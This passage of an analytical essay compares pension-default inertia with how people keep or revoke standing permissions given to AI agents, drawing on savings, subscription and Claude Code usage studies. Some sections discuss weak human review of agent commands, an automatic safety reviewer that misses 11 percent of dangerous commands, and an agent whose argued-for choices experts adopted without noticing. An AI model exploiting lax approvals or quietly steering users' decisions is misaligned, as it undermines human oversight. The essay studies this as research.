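Even when bias is mild, the simple rule holds only if people's ideal saving rates are unrelated to how biased they are and how hard they find opting out. Otherwise the employer should give some people's opt-outs more weight than others'. For example, if low-paid workers want to save less and also find the paperwork harder, sparing them the effort matters more. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also assume that the difficulty lies in carrying out a decision, not in working out what one wants. That is a serious limitation if Blumenstock and colleagues are right that this mental effort is the main obstacle.

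The mathematics is exact only as opt-out costs approach zero, when nearly everyone in the main version of the model opts out. In the 2020 paper's simulations, the rule performed almost perfectly when 95 percent of people opted out and somewhat less well when 40 percent did, though it still achieved at least 87 percent of the possible gain in the basic cases. Those simulations also let the employer fine people who stayed passive. A plan with a 5 percent opt-out rate is far from the conditions under which the rule works best.

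Goldin and Reck point out that the rule also leaves out people who would stay under either default. Suppose 5 in 100 employees leave default A and 8 leave default B. Under the rule, A is the better default. But if 90 of the 100 would stay under both, and most of those 90 would be better off with B, A may be the wrong choice. Carroll and colleagues also find cases in which a good default pushes some people to leave quickly when they would otherwise have put off a decision that mattered to them.

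The rule of picking the default with the fewest opt-outs is at best a way to choose between defaults. An employer who follows it still doesn't know whether the people who stayed are content with the default.

### Whether an unused right to leave is control

A defender of low opt-out rates might answer that none of this matters much, since people who can leave at any time are in control whether or not they leave. This is partly right. Someone who reads her statement every January and decides to stay exercises control each time, although the records show no action. The right to leave also lets her try an arrangement she is unsure about.

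We can put a rough value on it. Let *p* be the chance that the arrangement turns bad in a given year, *L* the loss if she then stays, *k* the cost of leaving and *a* the chance that she notices the problem and knows she can leave. When *L* is larger than *k*, the right is worth

*p* × *a* × (*L* − *k*)

If an arrangement has a 10 percent chance each year of losing someone $500, and leaving it costs $50, the option to leave is worth $45 a year to a person who is certain to notice the problem in time. It is worth $4.50 to someone with a one-in-ten chance of noticing, and nothing to someone who doesn't know that she is in the arrangement or that she can leave.

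The right to leave can still help that last person indirectly, because other customers may use it. Suppose a provider earns $20 a year from each customer and is considering a $2 fee increase. It gains $2 from everyone who stays and loses $20 from everyone who leaves, so the increase pays only if fewer than about 9 percent leave (2 ÷ 22). If 10 percent of customers review the new terms and half of them leave, the provider loses 5 percent of its customers and still makes more money. If 20 percent review the terms and half of them leave, it loses 10 percent and makes less than it would have with the old fee, so it has a reason not to raise the fee, which also protects the 80 percent who don't review the terms.

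The Danish subsidy cut suggests that an attentive minority could keep a provider's fees in check even where most people are passive, since 19 percent of contributors reacted. But that was a large change for people in the top tax bracket, and a provider could raise its fees in smaller steps. Attentive customers also protect the others only if the provider treats everyone alike, rather than offering discounts to those who complain and raising the price for the rest.

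A customer protected by other people's vigilance gets a fair deal but doesn't thereby have control. To have control, she must know about the arrangement and be able to end it without unreasonable effort or expense. The German mini-jobbers who were wrong about whether they were paying into the pension system lacked that knowledge, and so does the owner who deleted her agent's app and believes that the dog food orders have stopped. She has a legal right to revoke the agent's mandate, but since she thinks the orders have already ended, her failure to revoke it is no evidence that she wants more dog food.

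## Whether inertia in one financial decision predicts inertia in another

Using pension records to forecast how people will treat standing instructions to AI agents assumes that people who are passive about one financial arrangement will be passive about another. Some people may be passive by temperament, in which case an employee who ignores her pension would also ignore her agent. Alternatively, arrangements that continue by themselves may make most people passive, whatever their temperament. Danish records allow a direct test of the first explanation, and studies of subscriptions provide evidence on the second.

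### Pension reforms and falling mortgage rates in Denmark

Andersen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Are People Systematically Inactive Across Financial Decisions?*, identified 10,619 Danes who had a clear financial reason to change both their pension contributions and their mortgage between 2009 and 2016.

Two tax reforms gave Danes a reason to change their pension contributions. Before 2010, they could deduct unlimited contributions to an annuity pension, which pays out over 10 to 25 years. The deduction was capped at DKK 100,000 a year (about $14,400) from 2010 and at DKK 50,000 from 2012. The rules for life annuities, a close substitute that pays out until death, stayed the same, so someone who had been contributing more than the new limit could keep the tax break by moving the excess there. The researchers counted her as active if, after either reform, she cut her annuity pension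 contributions to the limit or below and paid more into a life annuity. Otherwise, they counted her as inactive.

Falling interest rates gave Danish borrowers a reason to change mortgages. The rate on 30-year fixed loans moved between 5 and 2 percent over the period, and borrowers could refinance without a credit review and add the fees to the loan. For each borrower, the researchers calculated how far the rate had to fall to make refinancing worthwhile, given the fees, the size of the loan and the time left on it. They counted a borrower as inactive if she didn't refinance in the year when the drop first passed that threshold.

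Sixty-five percent of people took no action on their pensions, and 79 percent took none on their mortgages. By a rough calculation, inaction on each decision cost the typical inactive person about 3 percent of a year's disposable income in the first year.

People's responses to the pension reforms did not predict whether they refinanced their mortgages. The share who failed to refinance was 79 percent both among people who were inactive on pensions and among those who had responded to a reform. About half the sample was inactive both times (0.65 × 0.79 = 51 percent), as we would expect if the two decisions were independent.

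Since the sums at stake differed between people and decisions, Andersen and colleagues also estimated a model in which person *i* is inactive in decision *j* when

μ*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢⱼ* > α*ⱼ* + β*xᵢⱼ*

Here *x* is the money at stake, β is the weight it carries, and α allows one kind of decision to be harder than another. The person's general tendency toward inaction, μ, is the same in both decisions, while ε covers whatever affects only one of them. The share of the remaining variation that comes from the person is

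ρ = var(μ) / (var(μ) + var(ε))

ρ is the share of the remaining differences that comes from stable personal traits. The estimate is almost exactly zero, with an upper bound of about 3 percent.

The researchers got a very different result when they compared the two pension reforms with each other. Among 3,728 people who had reason to respond to both, ρ was about 35 percent. If pensions and mortgages had shared a personal component that large, then under the model's assumptions about 85 percent of the inactive savers would have failed to refinance, compared with about 68 percent of the active ones. In fact, there was no gap between the two groups. Some people seem to neglect their pensions repeatedly, but they are no more likely than others to neglect their mortgages.

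### A passive type or a passive majority

These results are strong evidence against a general passive type, at least among Danes with mortgages and private pensions. If they hold more widely, a company that knew a customer had never adjusted her pension would still know little about whether she would revoke an agent's mandate. Her age, income and education wouldn't help much either. People with financial training were about 7 percentage points less likely to be inactive on pensions and 5 points less likely on mortgages, but all the observed characteristics together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in either decision.

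The results are compatible with high average inertia in both settings. Someone who knew only the pension figure and guessed that most borrowers would also fail to refinance promptly would have been right, though less clearly so over a longer period. When the researchers counted anyone who responded by 2016 as active, inaction fell to 48 percent for pensions and 55 percent for mortgages, and inaction in one was still unrelated to inaction in the other.

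The sample is far from typical of working-age Danes. Its members had more than twice the average income, and 55 percent had a higher education, compared with 27 percent of the working-age population. All of them had taken out a mortgage and paid their own money into a private pension, so the sample probably has few people who avoid financial decisions altogether. Those people would be the most likely to show inertia across different financial decisions.

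Errors in classifying people could also hide a link. For example, a borrower who planned to move might sensibly have kept her old loan, and the researchers could only estimate her chance of moving from traits such as age and family situation. They tried several other definitions of inaction, including one based on the rule of thumb that Danish banks give their customers, and ρ stayed below 1 percent. The highest estimate for any subgroup was 5 percent, among people with above-median incomes.

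In a policy brief on the study, Andersen and colleagues recommend making decisions simpler and the gains more visible for everyone, since there is no inattentive group to target. That advice fits their data well, but both Danish decisions involved reacting to a new opportunity, whereas revoking a mandate means stopping something already running.

### What happens when a subscriber's card expires

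A subscription is a closer match to a standing instruction to an AI agent, because the customer authorizes a company to charge her card every month until she tells it to stop. Unlike an agent, though, the company doesn't choose what to buy.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large American payment card network to study what subscribers do when they have to decide again whether to keep a subscription. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the customer usually has to give the subscription company her new details, or the subscription ends. The new card therefore briefly changes the default from renewal to cancellation, whether or not she was thinking about the subscription.

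The researchers followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. About 2 percent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement. The effect covers two months because the researchers couldn't date replacements exactly. Customers are unlikely to have just moved their spending to another card, because their purchases of gas and groceries returned to the old level.

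The researchers estimated attention from these figures by assuming that a subscriber who no longer thinks the service is worth its price cancels only in a month when she thinks about it, and that everyone thinks about it when a new card arrives. The estimated chance of thinking about it in an ordinary month averaged 18 percent across the ten services and ranged from 4.5 to 50 percent. If that chance is λ, a subscriber who still doesn't want the service takes 1/λ months on average to cancel. This works out to two months at the service with the most attentive customers, between five and six months at the average λ, and about 22 months at the service with the least attentive.

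By this estimate, inattention raised the companies' revenue from a given group of subscribers by 87 percent on average, ranging from 14 to 230 percent depending on the service. Einav and colleagues also tried a model in which subscribers always pay attention but face a switching cost. It fitted the records nearly as well and gave an average increase of 120 percent. They suspect that inattention matters more, but call the evidence circumstantial. The 18 percent figure is therefore an estimate of attention only if inattention, rather than a switching cost, keeps people subscribed.

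The researchers also tested whether the large differences between services came from the services or from their customers. For four pairs of services, they looked separately at people who subscribed to both. If personal habits explained the differences, the estimates for the two services should have been closer together in this group. This was true for two of the four pairs.

Cancellations of different subscriptions on the same account were also no more closely linked when a new card arrived than at other times. This gives no sign that people used the occasion to review everything they were paying for. However, the 1.4 percent of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive than the rest. So individual differences exist here too, but they don't obviously explain why unwilling customers stay with one service for two months and another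 for almost two years.

Even with this much inertia, subscribers leave faster than pension savers do. Participation among automatically enrolled employees at the American health company hardly fell after their first months, whereas these services lost about 2 percent of their original customers every month. Even when people are inattentive, many can still cancel if enough of them stop wanting what they are paying for.

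### Readers who foresaw their own inertia

Card records cover only people who have already subscribed, whereas *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) follows 1.4 million readers from when they reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in the summer of 2018. The newspaper randomly offered each reader a trial that would either renew automatically or end by itself. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). After the trial, everyone faced the same prices, €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. To cancel, a subscriber had to phone, write or use a contact page.

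Readers who saw the auto-renewing offer were 35 percent less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period (roughly 23 in 10,000 readers, compared with 35 in 10,000 in the other group). Based on how readers reacted to the €0.99 charge, the researchers estimate that auto-renewal put off as many people as raising the trial price by €4 would have.

People who accepted auto-renewal often kept paying for a subscription they didn't use. Among those who took one version of the auto-renewing trial and were still subscribed afterwards, about half visited the website in the next two weeks, compared with 91 percent of those who actively renewed after the equivalent auto-canceling trial. The researchers estimate that a subscriber with inertia who wants to cancel has an 85 percent chance of failing to in any given month, close to the 82 percent implied by the average in the American card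 data.

A reader who knows this about herself has good reason to refuse a free trial. Suppose the newspaper will be worth nothing to her once the trial is over, and that she has an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel before each payment. Her expected cost is

0.85 × €19.99 + 0.85² × €19.99 + (0.85³ + 0.85⁴ + …) × €34.99 ≈ €175

Someone who reliably cancels the trial on time would pay nothing. A person with inertia who wrongly believes she will cancel on time expects the same, so she accepts the trial and pays €175 on average.

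Miller and colleagues estimate that 46 percent of readers have this kind of inertia and that about 92 percent of those know it. In other versions of the analysis, as many as 64 percent have it and as few as 83 percent of those know it. The model treats people as either fully aware or wholly unaware of their inertia, which is surely too simple, since many of us know that we are forgetful but underestimate how much. The exact percentages depend on the model, but the drop in sign-ups is a solid experimental result.

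Some readers may also have refused the auto-renewing offer out of annoyance. After the trial, both groups could subscribe on the same terms, but fewer of the readers who had seen that offer ever subscribed. Over the whole period, including the trial, the newspaper gained 23 percent fewer subscribers from this group than from the other. The researchers attribute part of this difference to a lasting dislike of a company that had tried to exploit readers' inertia.

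A study of existing customers alone would have missed this. Among people who took a trial and then paid for at least a month, auto-renewal seems to increase conversion to a paid subscription by 1,200 percent. The comparison leaves out people who refused the offer and those who let an auto-canceling trial lapse and later subscribed under another contract. It also overweights readers who don't foresee their inertia, because they are up to five times as common among people who accept auto-renewal as among readers in general.

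An employee whose company enrolls her automatically can't protect herself from her own neglect by declining to sign up. Her only remedy is to opt out, which is the kind of task she tends to put off. The owner of an agent mandate can choose before it starts. If she knows she will forget about it, she may insist on a dog food order that lapses every month, or keep buying the food herself. A provider that offers only mandates that continue until revoked may therefore see few revocations partly because the people most worried about forgetting never gave it a mandate.

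### Subscribers who never agreed

Some subscribers have had no more chance than these employees to refuse in advance. Between 2000 and 2007, an American telemarketing firm called Suntasia tricked hundreds of thousands of people into revealing their bank account numbers, then charged them every month for practically worthless subscriptions. After the Federal Trade Commission sued, a court ruled on the subscriptions that were still active. It canceled the newer ones unless the customer asked to continue, and let the older ones run unless the customer phoned or returned a form to cancel. Both groups received a letter explaining the case.

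Letzler, Sandler and colleagues (2017) compared the results in *Knowing when to Quit*. In the first group, 99.8 percent of customers got out. Only 36.8 percent of the second group did, according to an article on LSE Blogs by Ania Jaroszewicz, one of the researchers. Customers in the second group had already had more time to leave, so those remaining may have been somewhat more passive, but that can hardly explain a gap of 63 percentage points. Satisfaction with the subscriptions is also an unlikely explanation, since very few customers ever used them.

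The Suntasia records also show that the form of a decision can change who is passive. Before the letters, customers in poorer and less educated neighborhoods were about 2 percentage points more likely to cancel than those in better-off ones. When customers had to respond to the court's complicated five-paragraph letter, those in better-off neighborhoods were 6.5 points more likely to do so. A forecast based only on the first period would have been wrong about which group was less likely to respond to the letter.

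### The warning from Sweden

Some of the researchers with the strongest evidence of persistence have cautioned against generalizing from it. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu found that Swedish savers mostly kept their initial choices for up to sixteen years, but on Oxford Law Blogs they described their subject as "one specific context." Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* reports their warning against broad claims about how long nudges last. Nudges range from default funds to reminders and the size of the type on a form, and the behavior they are meant to influence varies just as widely. The researchers expect persistence to depend heavily on context.

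As for which contexts matter, they write in a passage quoted in *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018) that it seems a good bet that "nudges will have the longest life when people are ..." This is plausible, but it is hard to use for prediction without some way to tell who is on autopilot other than seeing that they haven't changed anything.

The Swedish plan also shows how much the circumstances around a default can matter. When it opened in 2000, the government and the fund companies advertised heavily to persuade people to choose their own investments, and 67 percent did. The campaigns soon faded, and the share of new members who made a choice fell to 18 percent in 2001 and about 1 percent by 2016. The later members were mostly young people and immigrants, so advertising may not explain the whole decline. Even so, a researcher who had seen figures from only 2000 or only 2016 would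 have misjudged how willing Swedes are to reject a default fund.

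## How people have treated permissions given to AI agents

Most of the direct evidence on how people treat an AI agent's permissions comes from programmers, who took up agents early and use them heavily. Users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so they see what the agent is doing far more often than savers look at a pension account. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and supplies most of the figures on it, has a commercial interest in people letting the agent do more, and outsiders can't check its records.

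Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it started in manual mode, in which it stops for approval before most actions that could change something. The user could approve only that action, tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind, or turn off the prompts altogether. The last two choices are standing permissions, which stay in force without further approval, much as an agent mandate does.

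### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Manual approval was the default, so users had to opt out of it to let the agent run this way.

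Interruptions rose too. New users stopped the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. Giving an agent more freedom can lead to more interruptions because it changes how users object. In manual mode, a user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, before it runs. Once she has turned the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent, so the same objection counts as an interruption instead of a refusal.

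A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt a share *m* of turns when they have prompts and a share *a* when they don't, and that all sessions are equally long. Then

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

which gives *m* = 1 percent and *a* = 21 percent. The move away from prompts could therefore account for the whole rise only if people interrupt about 21 times as often without prompts as with them. That is possible, but other causes probably contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, and acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

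Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that even experienced users leave 90-odd percent of turns uninterrupted. Not every interruption is a complaint. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in the largest group, 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

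People may also intervene less because the agent has improved, rather than out of inertia. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The comparison by experience has the same weakness as the pension studies, since it covers only people who stayed. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Most people who distrusted the agent would have quit long before that. Some of the increase in automatic approval may therefore reflect who remained rather than a change in anyone's habits.

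### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which ask to run a command, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the approval rate for prompts as 93 percent. The rise could mean that users became less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that different people were using it.

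One reason for the gap between prompts and plans is that users see the plan as theirs to decide. In its June study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Plans are also less frequent and easier to judge. Someone who asked for a faster web page can tell whether a plan would give her one, but she may have no opinion on one of the many commands the agent asks to run.

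The 97 percent approval rate has a different mechanism from pension inertia, though the two look similar. An employee who ignores her pension keeps saving, but when a user ignores a permission prompt, the agent stops. The user may approve by reflex, but she still has to act, and she has to act again at the next prompt. The table shows the difference, using figures from Anthropic's February and August publications.

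| What the user does | How often | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a single command | 3% of prompts | The agent waits |
| Rejects a plan | 39% of plans | The agent waits |
| Interrupts the agent | About 5–9% of turns | The agent continues |
| Bypasses prompts or clicks "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users, at some point | The agent keeps asking |
| Withdraws such a permission | No published figure | The agent continues without asking |

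The last row corresponds to revocation. The row above it shows only that most users had granted a standing permission at least once. Some of the 62 percent may have bypassed the prompts for an afternoon and then gone back to approving each shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Others may have clicked "don't ask again" months earlier and forgotten about it.

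Settings files give a slightly better idea of what people leave in place. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can use Python to do almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. This is a net figure, so some people may have deleted their rules, but far more must have added them.

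OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, let it run every command that begins with "python". OpenAI, like Anthropic, was introducing an automatic reviewer at the time, and evidence that people review badly supports the case for one.

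It's easy to see why programmers leave manual mode. If someone gets 100 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, the default takes about eight minutes of her day and, probably worse, breaks her concentration 100 times. Turning off the prompts takes a moment and brings immediate relief, so present bias pushes her toward the change. In an American pension, present bias usually discourages change. These users left a default that kept bothering them, as employees at the British firm left the 12 percent contribution rate. But they left it to give the agent more authority, which is the opposite of revoking permission.

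### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's August announcement also includes an experiment on whether people read what they approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

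Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment's conditions may have made people look more careless than they are, because nobody's own files were at risk and a paid tester who wants to finish has little reason to study each command. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. The experiment doesn't measure how often a programmer working on her employer's live database would miss such a command, but its results make it hard to believe that most users read most prompts.

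It also gives a rough measure, which pension records lack, of how many people review a setting before they accept it. If every tester who read the dangerous command refused it, 13.6 percent read it. The true share is probably higher, since some will have read the command without understanding the danger. If ordinary users read 13.6 percent of their prompts and refuse 3 percent of all prompts, they refuse 22 percent of those they read (3 ÷ 13.6), which is much closer to the 39 percent of plans they reject. This calculation mixes two groups and assumes that nobody refuses a prompt unread, so the 22 percent is only an illustration. Still, it shows how people could approve 97 percent of prompts overall and yet fairly often refuse the ones they read.

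Even when people look at a decision, they may not judge it independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that option. The participants didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

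If the agent settled a share *d* of these decisions and had no influence on the rest, then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, so *d* is 72 percent. Yet more than half the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all when justifying their choices. Some may have agreed with the agent because they found its arguments persuasive, not because they deferred to it. The sample is small, and the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows program, although a company selling an agent has little to gain from the finding that experts defer to it without noticing. The trial concerns judgments within a task, not permissions, but it is a reason for caution about override rates, because a person who takes part in every decision and seldom overrules the agent may not know how much of the result is hers, and neither may an observer.

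### Automatic review becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, allows most of them and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which many people who don't write software use.

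This change is the closest counterpart so far to automatic enrollment. A user who does nothing now delegates approvals, whereas before she kept approving each action herself. Opting out is also very easy, since pressing two keys switches a running session to another mode, but a user who wants manual approval every time also has to change her default setting.

This change is the best test yet of whether people stay with a default that gives an AI agent more authority, but nobody seems to have published the share of users who switched back. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the press coverage gives it, and Anthropic may not have calculated it.

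A single count of everyone who left auto mode would be hard to interpret, because it would combine people who want more control and go back to approving each action with people who want less and turn off the checks altogether. Before the change, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

The change also left out many of the people with the strongest views. Anthropic automatically made auto mode the default only for users who had never set one. Users who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch, and settings fixed by a team's administrator stayed as they were. The users Anthropic moved had therefore shown the least interest in the setting, and we would expect them to keep the new default more often than users in general. Answers to the one-time prompt might be more revealing, since they came from people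 who had a known preference and were asked directly.

The effects of advice and inertia are harder to separate here than in the Afghan experiment. Anthropic announced its default with a long explanation of why auto mode is safer, including that it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Simon Willison, a developer independent of the company, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still let through the other 11 percent. A user who read either account and stayed in auto mode may have made a good decision. Some employers made the decision for their staff. Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees.

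Anthropic could learn how much the default matters from the way it staggered the change. Large companies on its Enterprise plan and customers who reach Claude Code through cloud services kept manual approval as the default for longer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that auto mode is now the built-in starting mode in newer versions of the software on every plan. For some weeks, then, similar programmers had different defaults, like employees hired just before and just after an automatic enrollment date. Anthropic could compare how each group's sessions ran a few months later. The groups aren't identical, since companies on Enterprise plans often have stricter rules, but Anthropic could compare each with its own earlier behavior.

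### Agents that can spend money

Agents have spent little of consumers' money so far. Mastercard's May 2026 report, *The race for intent, consent*, cites another firm's benchmarks in which agents are involved in about 0.4 percent of online purchases worldwide, and 0.2 percent by value. By those figures, the average purchase involving an agent is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Few of these purchases are likely to involve an agent mandate, because Mastercard reports that agents still mostly search and recommend while a person approves the payment.

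The American brokerage Robinhood introduced a virtual credit card for agents in May 2026 that allows standing permission to spend. The customer connects an agent to the card, sets a spending limit and chooses whether the agent needs her approval (Robinhood, 2026). She can ask to approve every purchase or only those above a certain amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*. Fortune (2026) reports that around 700,000 customers have the company's Gold card. These customers could use an agent card, but the figure does not show how many do.

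The spending limit is the setting most like a default contribution rate. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, reports a preset limit of $100 a month for each AI provider. A customer who connected agents from two providers and never changed the setting could therefore spend at most $200 a month through them. According to Robinhood's announcement, customers set a limit when they sign up, so it isn't clear how many simply accept $100. The share who later change the limit would show how common it is to adjust the arrangement without ending it.

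Ending the permission looks simple. Robinhood tells customers on its product page, *Agentic Credit Card*, that they can revoke access at any time by deleting the virtual card. But Robinhood doesn't report on its pages how many customers have done this, and no other provider seems to have published a cancellation rate for agent payments. Robinhood has an obvious reason to present the card as safe and easy to control, and it offers 3 percent cash back on whatever the agent buys.

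Even a published rate would need context. Robinhood suggests using the card to get presale concert tickets, buy a particular pair of sneakers when the price drops or book a table at a popular restaurant. A customer whose agent bought her tickets in June no longer needs the permission, but she has little reason to delete the card and nothing to remind her of it. A provider would therefore learn more by counting cards that agents still use separately from those idle for months.

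### What people say they would allow

Surveys suggest that few consumers want to give an agent this much authority. Mastercard's report cites an Accenture survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries. Most were open to having an agent help them shop, but only 9 percent were open to an AI buying things independently within limits they had set, an arrangement close to an agent mandate. The report also cites a Gartner survey in which about one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

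All three companies have a commercial interest in this subject. Accenture and Gartner advise businesses on new technology, and Mastercard is developing systems to verify what a customer has authorized an agent to do. A finding that consumers hold back because they lack trust helps a company that sells ways to build that trust. This interest doesn't make the 9 percent figure wrong, and a company hoping for growth in agent payments might have preferred a higher number.

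Some evidence suggests that people act as cautiously as they talk. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It had scaled the feature back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few shoppers completed a purchase. But shoppers still had to approve each purchase themselves, so they may have disliked the product selection or the checkout process more than delegation.

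Claude Code users, by contrast, gave their agent more freedom as they got used to it. Most of the survey respondents have never had an agent buy anything for them, and their views may change in the same way if their first few purchases go well. But as Anthropic's February study notes, programmers can test software and review it before release, which makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes. A shopper may not find out about a bad purchase until it arrives.

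If the survey is right about who would give an agent a mandate, it also affects how we should read any future revocation rate. Imagine that 90 of 1,000 consumers give an agent a mandate and 9 of them revoke it within a year. The provider could truthfully say that 90 percent of its customers had kept their mandates, but only 81 of the 1,000 consumers would still have one, and 910 would have declined to give one at all.

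## Where the pension comparison holds and where it fails

Pension plans and agent mandates share one important feature, which is that both continue if the person does nothing. They differ in most other ways. Some of the differences would likely make people revoke mandates more often than automatically enrolled savers leave their plan, and others less often. The table compares a typical American 401(k) with a mandate to make purchases, and its last column gives the likely effect of each difference.

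| Feature | Workplace pension | Agent mandate | Likely effect on revocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The employer enrolls the employee | The user grants it | Rarer, especially in the first weeks |
| Discretion | Payroll repeats a fixed rule | The agent makes a new choice each time | More common |
| Changes after consent | Mostly scheduled and announced | An update can change the agent's choices | More common if users notice |
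| Seeing results | Pay stubs and occasional statements | Anything from a monthly parcel to nothing at all | More common for visible purchases |
| When losses hurt | Mostly in retirement | Mostly now | More common |
| Effort of leaving | A form, call or website | One tap, or a long handover | More common for simple mandates |
| Reversing one action | Savings are usually locked in | Depends on the merchant | Rarer where returns are easy |
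| What the party setting the default gains | The employer may have to pay a match | The provider may earn a fee on each sale | Rarer if the provider discourages leaving |
| Legal duty to the user | Prudence and loyalty in choosing the default fund | No equivalent federal duty | More common if users discover poor service |

At the American health company, about 15 percent of new hires, who had been enrolled without asking, left the plan in their first month. People who don't want an agent acting for them will never give one standing instructions, so there should be no similar wave of early departures. A few users may still leave early because they only wanted to see what the agent could do.

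Most rows point toward more revocations, but several of these effects depend on the user paying attention. The earlier formula for opt-out rates carries over, with an extra term for following through. If *r* is the chance that she thinks about the mandate in a given month, *c* the chance that she then decides to end it and *f* the chance that she acts on that decision, then

monthly revocation rate = *r* × *c* × *f*

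Visible purchases raise *r*, bad purchases raise *c* and an easy exit raises *f*. Because the three are multiplied, a very low value for one can keep the product low even when the others are high.

If the dog's owner can return an unwanted bag for free, she can override the agent and keep the mandate, much as American savers refuse a scheduled contribution increase but stay in the plan. If she can't return it, revoking the mandate protects her only against future mistakes. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that payments may be difficult or impossible to reverse once they are legally final.

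### The duties of employers and agent providers

American employers who choose a default fund have legal duties that most firms offering agents do not. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) makes the people who run a plan fiduciaries, who must act in the savers' interest. ERIC (2026), an association of large employers, describes "twin duties of prudence and loyalty" and notes that savers can sue over neglect or self-dealing. Prudence means acting as a careful person familiar with such matters would. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) explains that courts judge how the fiduciary reached a decision, not how the investment turned out. An employer that investigated a fund properly is therefore not liable just because the fund lost money.

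A further rule covers employees who never pick a fund. In the version published by the Department of Labor (2010), an employee who could have chosen her investments but didn't counts as having exercised control over them. Her employer is then not liable for losses that result simply from putting her savings in the default fund. The law thus treats silence as a decision, which is a generous reading of an unopened letter. But employers get this protection only if they meet certain conditions:

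- They must normally send a notice at least 30 days before the first investment and again before each plan year. It has to explain the fund's aims, risks and fees in terms an average saver can understand.
- They must let savers move their money to another fund at least once every three months, with no exit charges in the first 90 days.
- They must keep the company's own stock out of the default fund, with narrow exceptions.

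Even then, the employer must choose the fund prudently and keep monitoring it, and ERISA's ban on self-dealing still applies. An employer that manages the default fund itself remains liable for how it does so, according to the Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2008-03* (2008). The rule protects savers from a badly chosen fund, but it doesn't require the employer to show that 3 percent is a sensible contribution rate.

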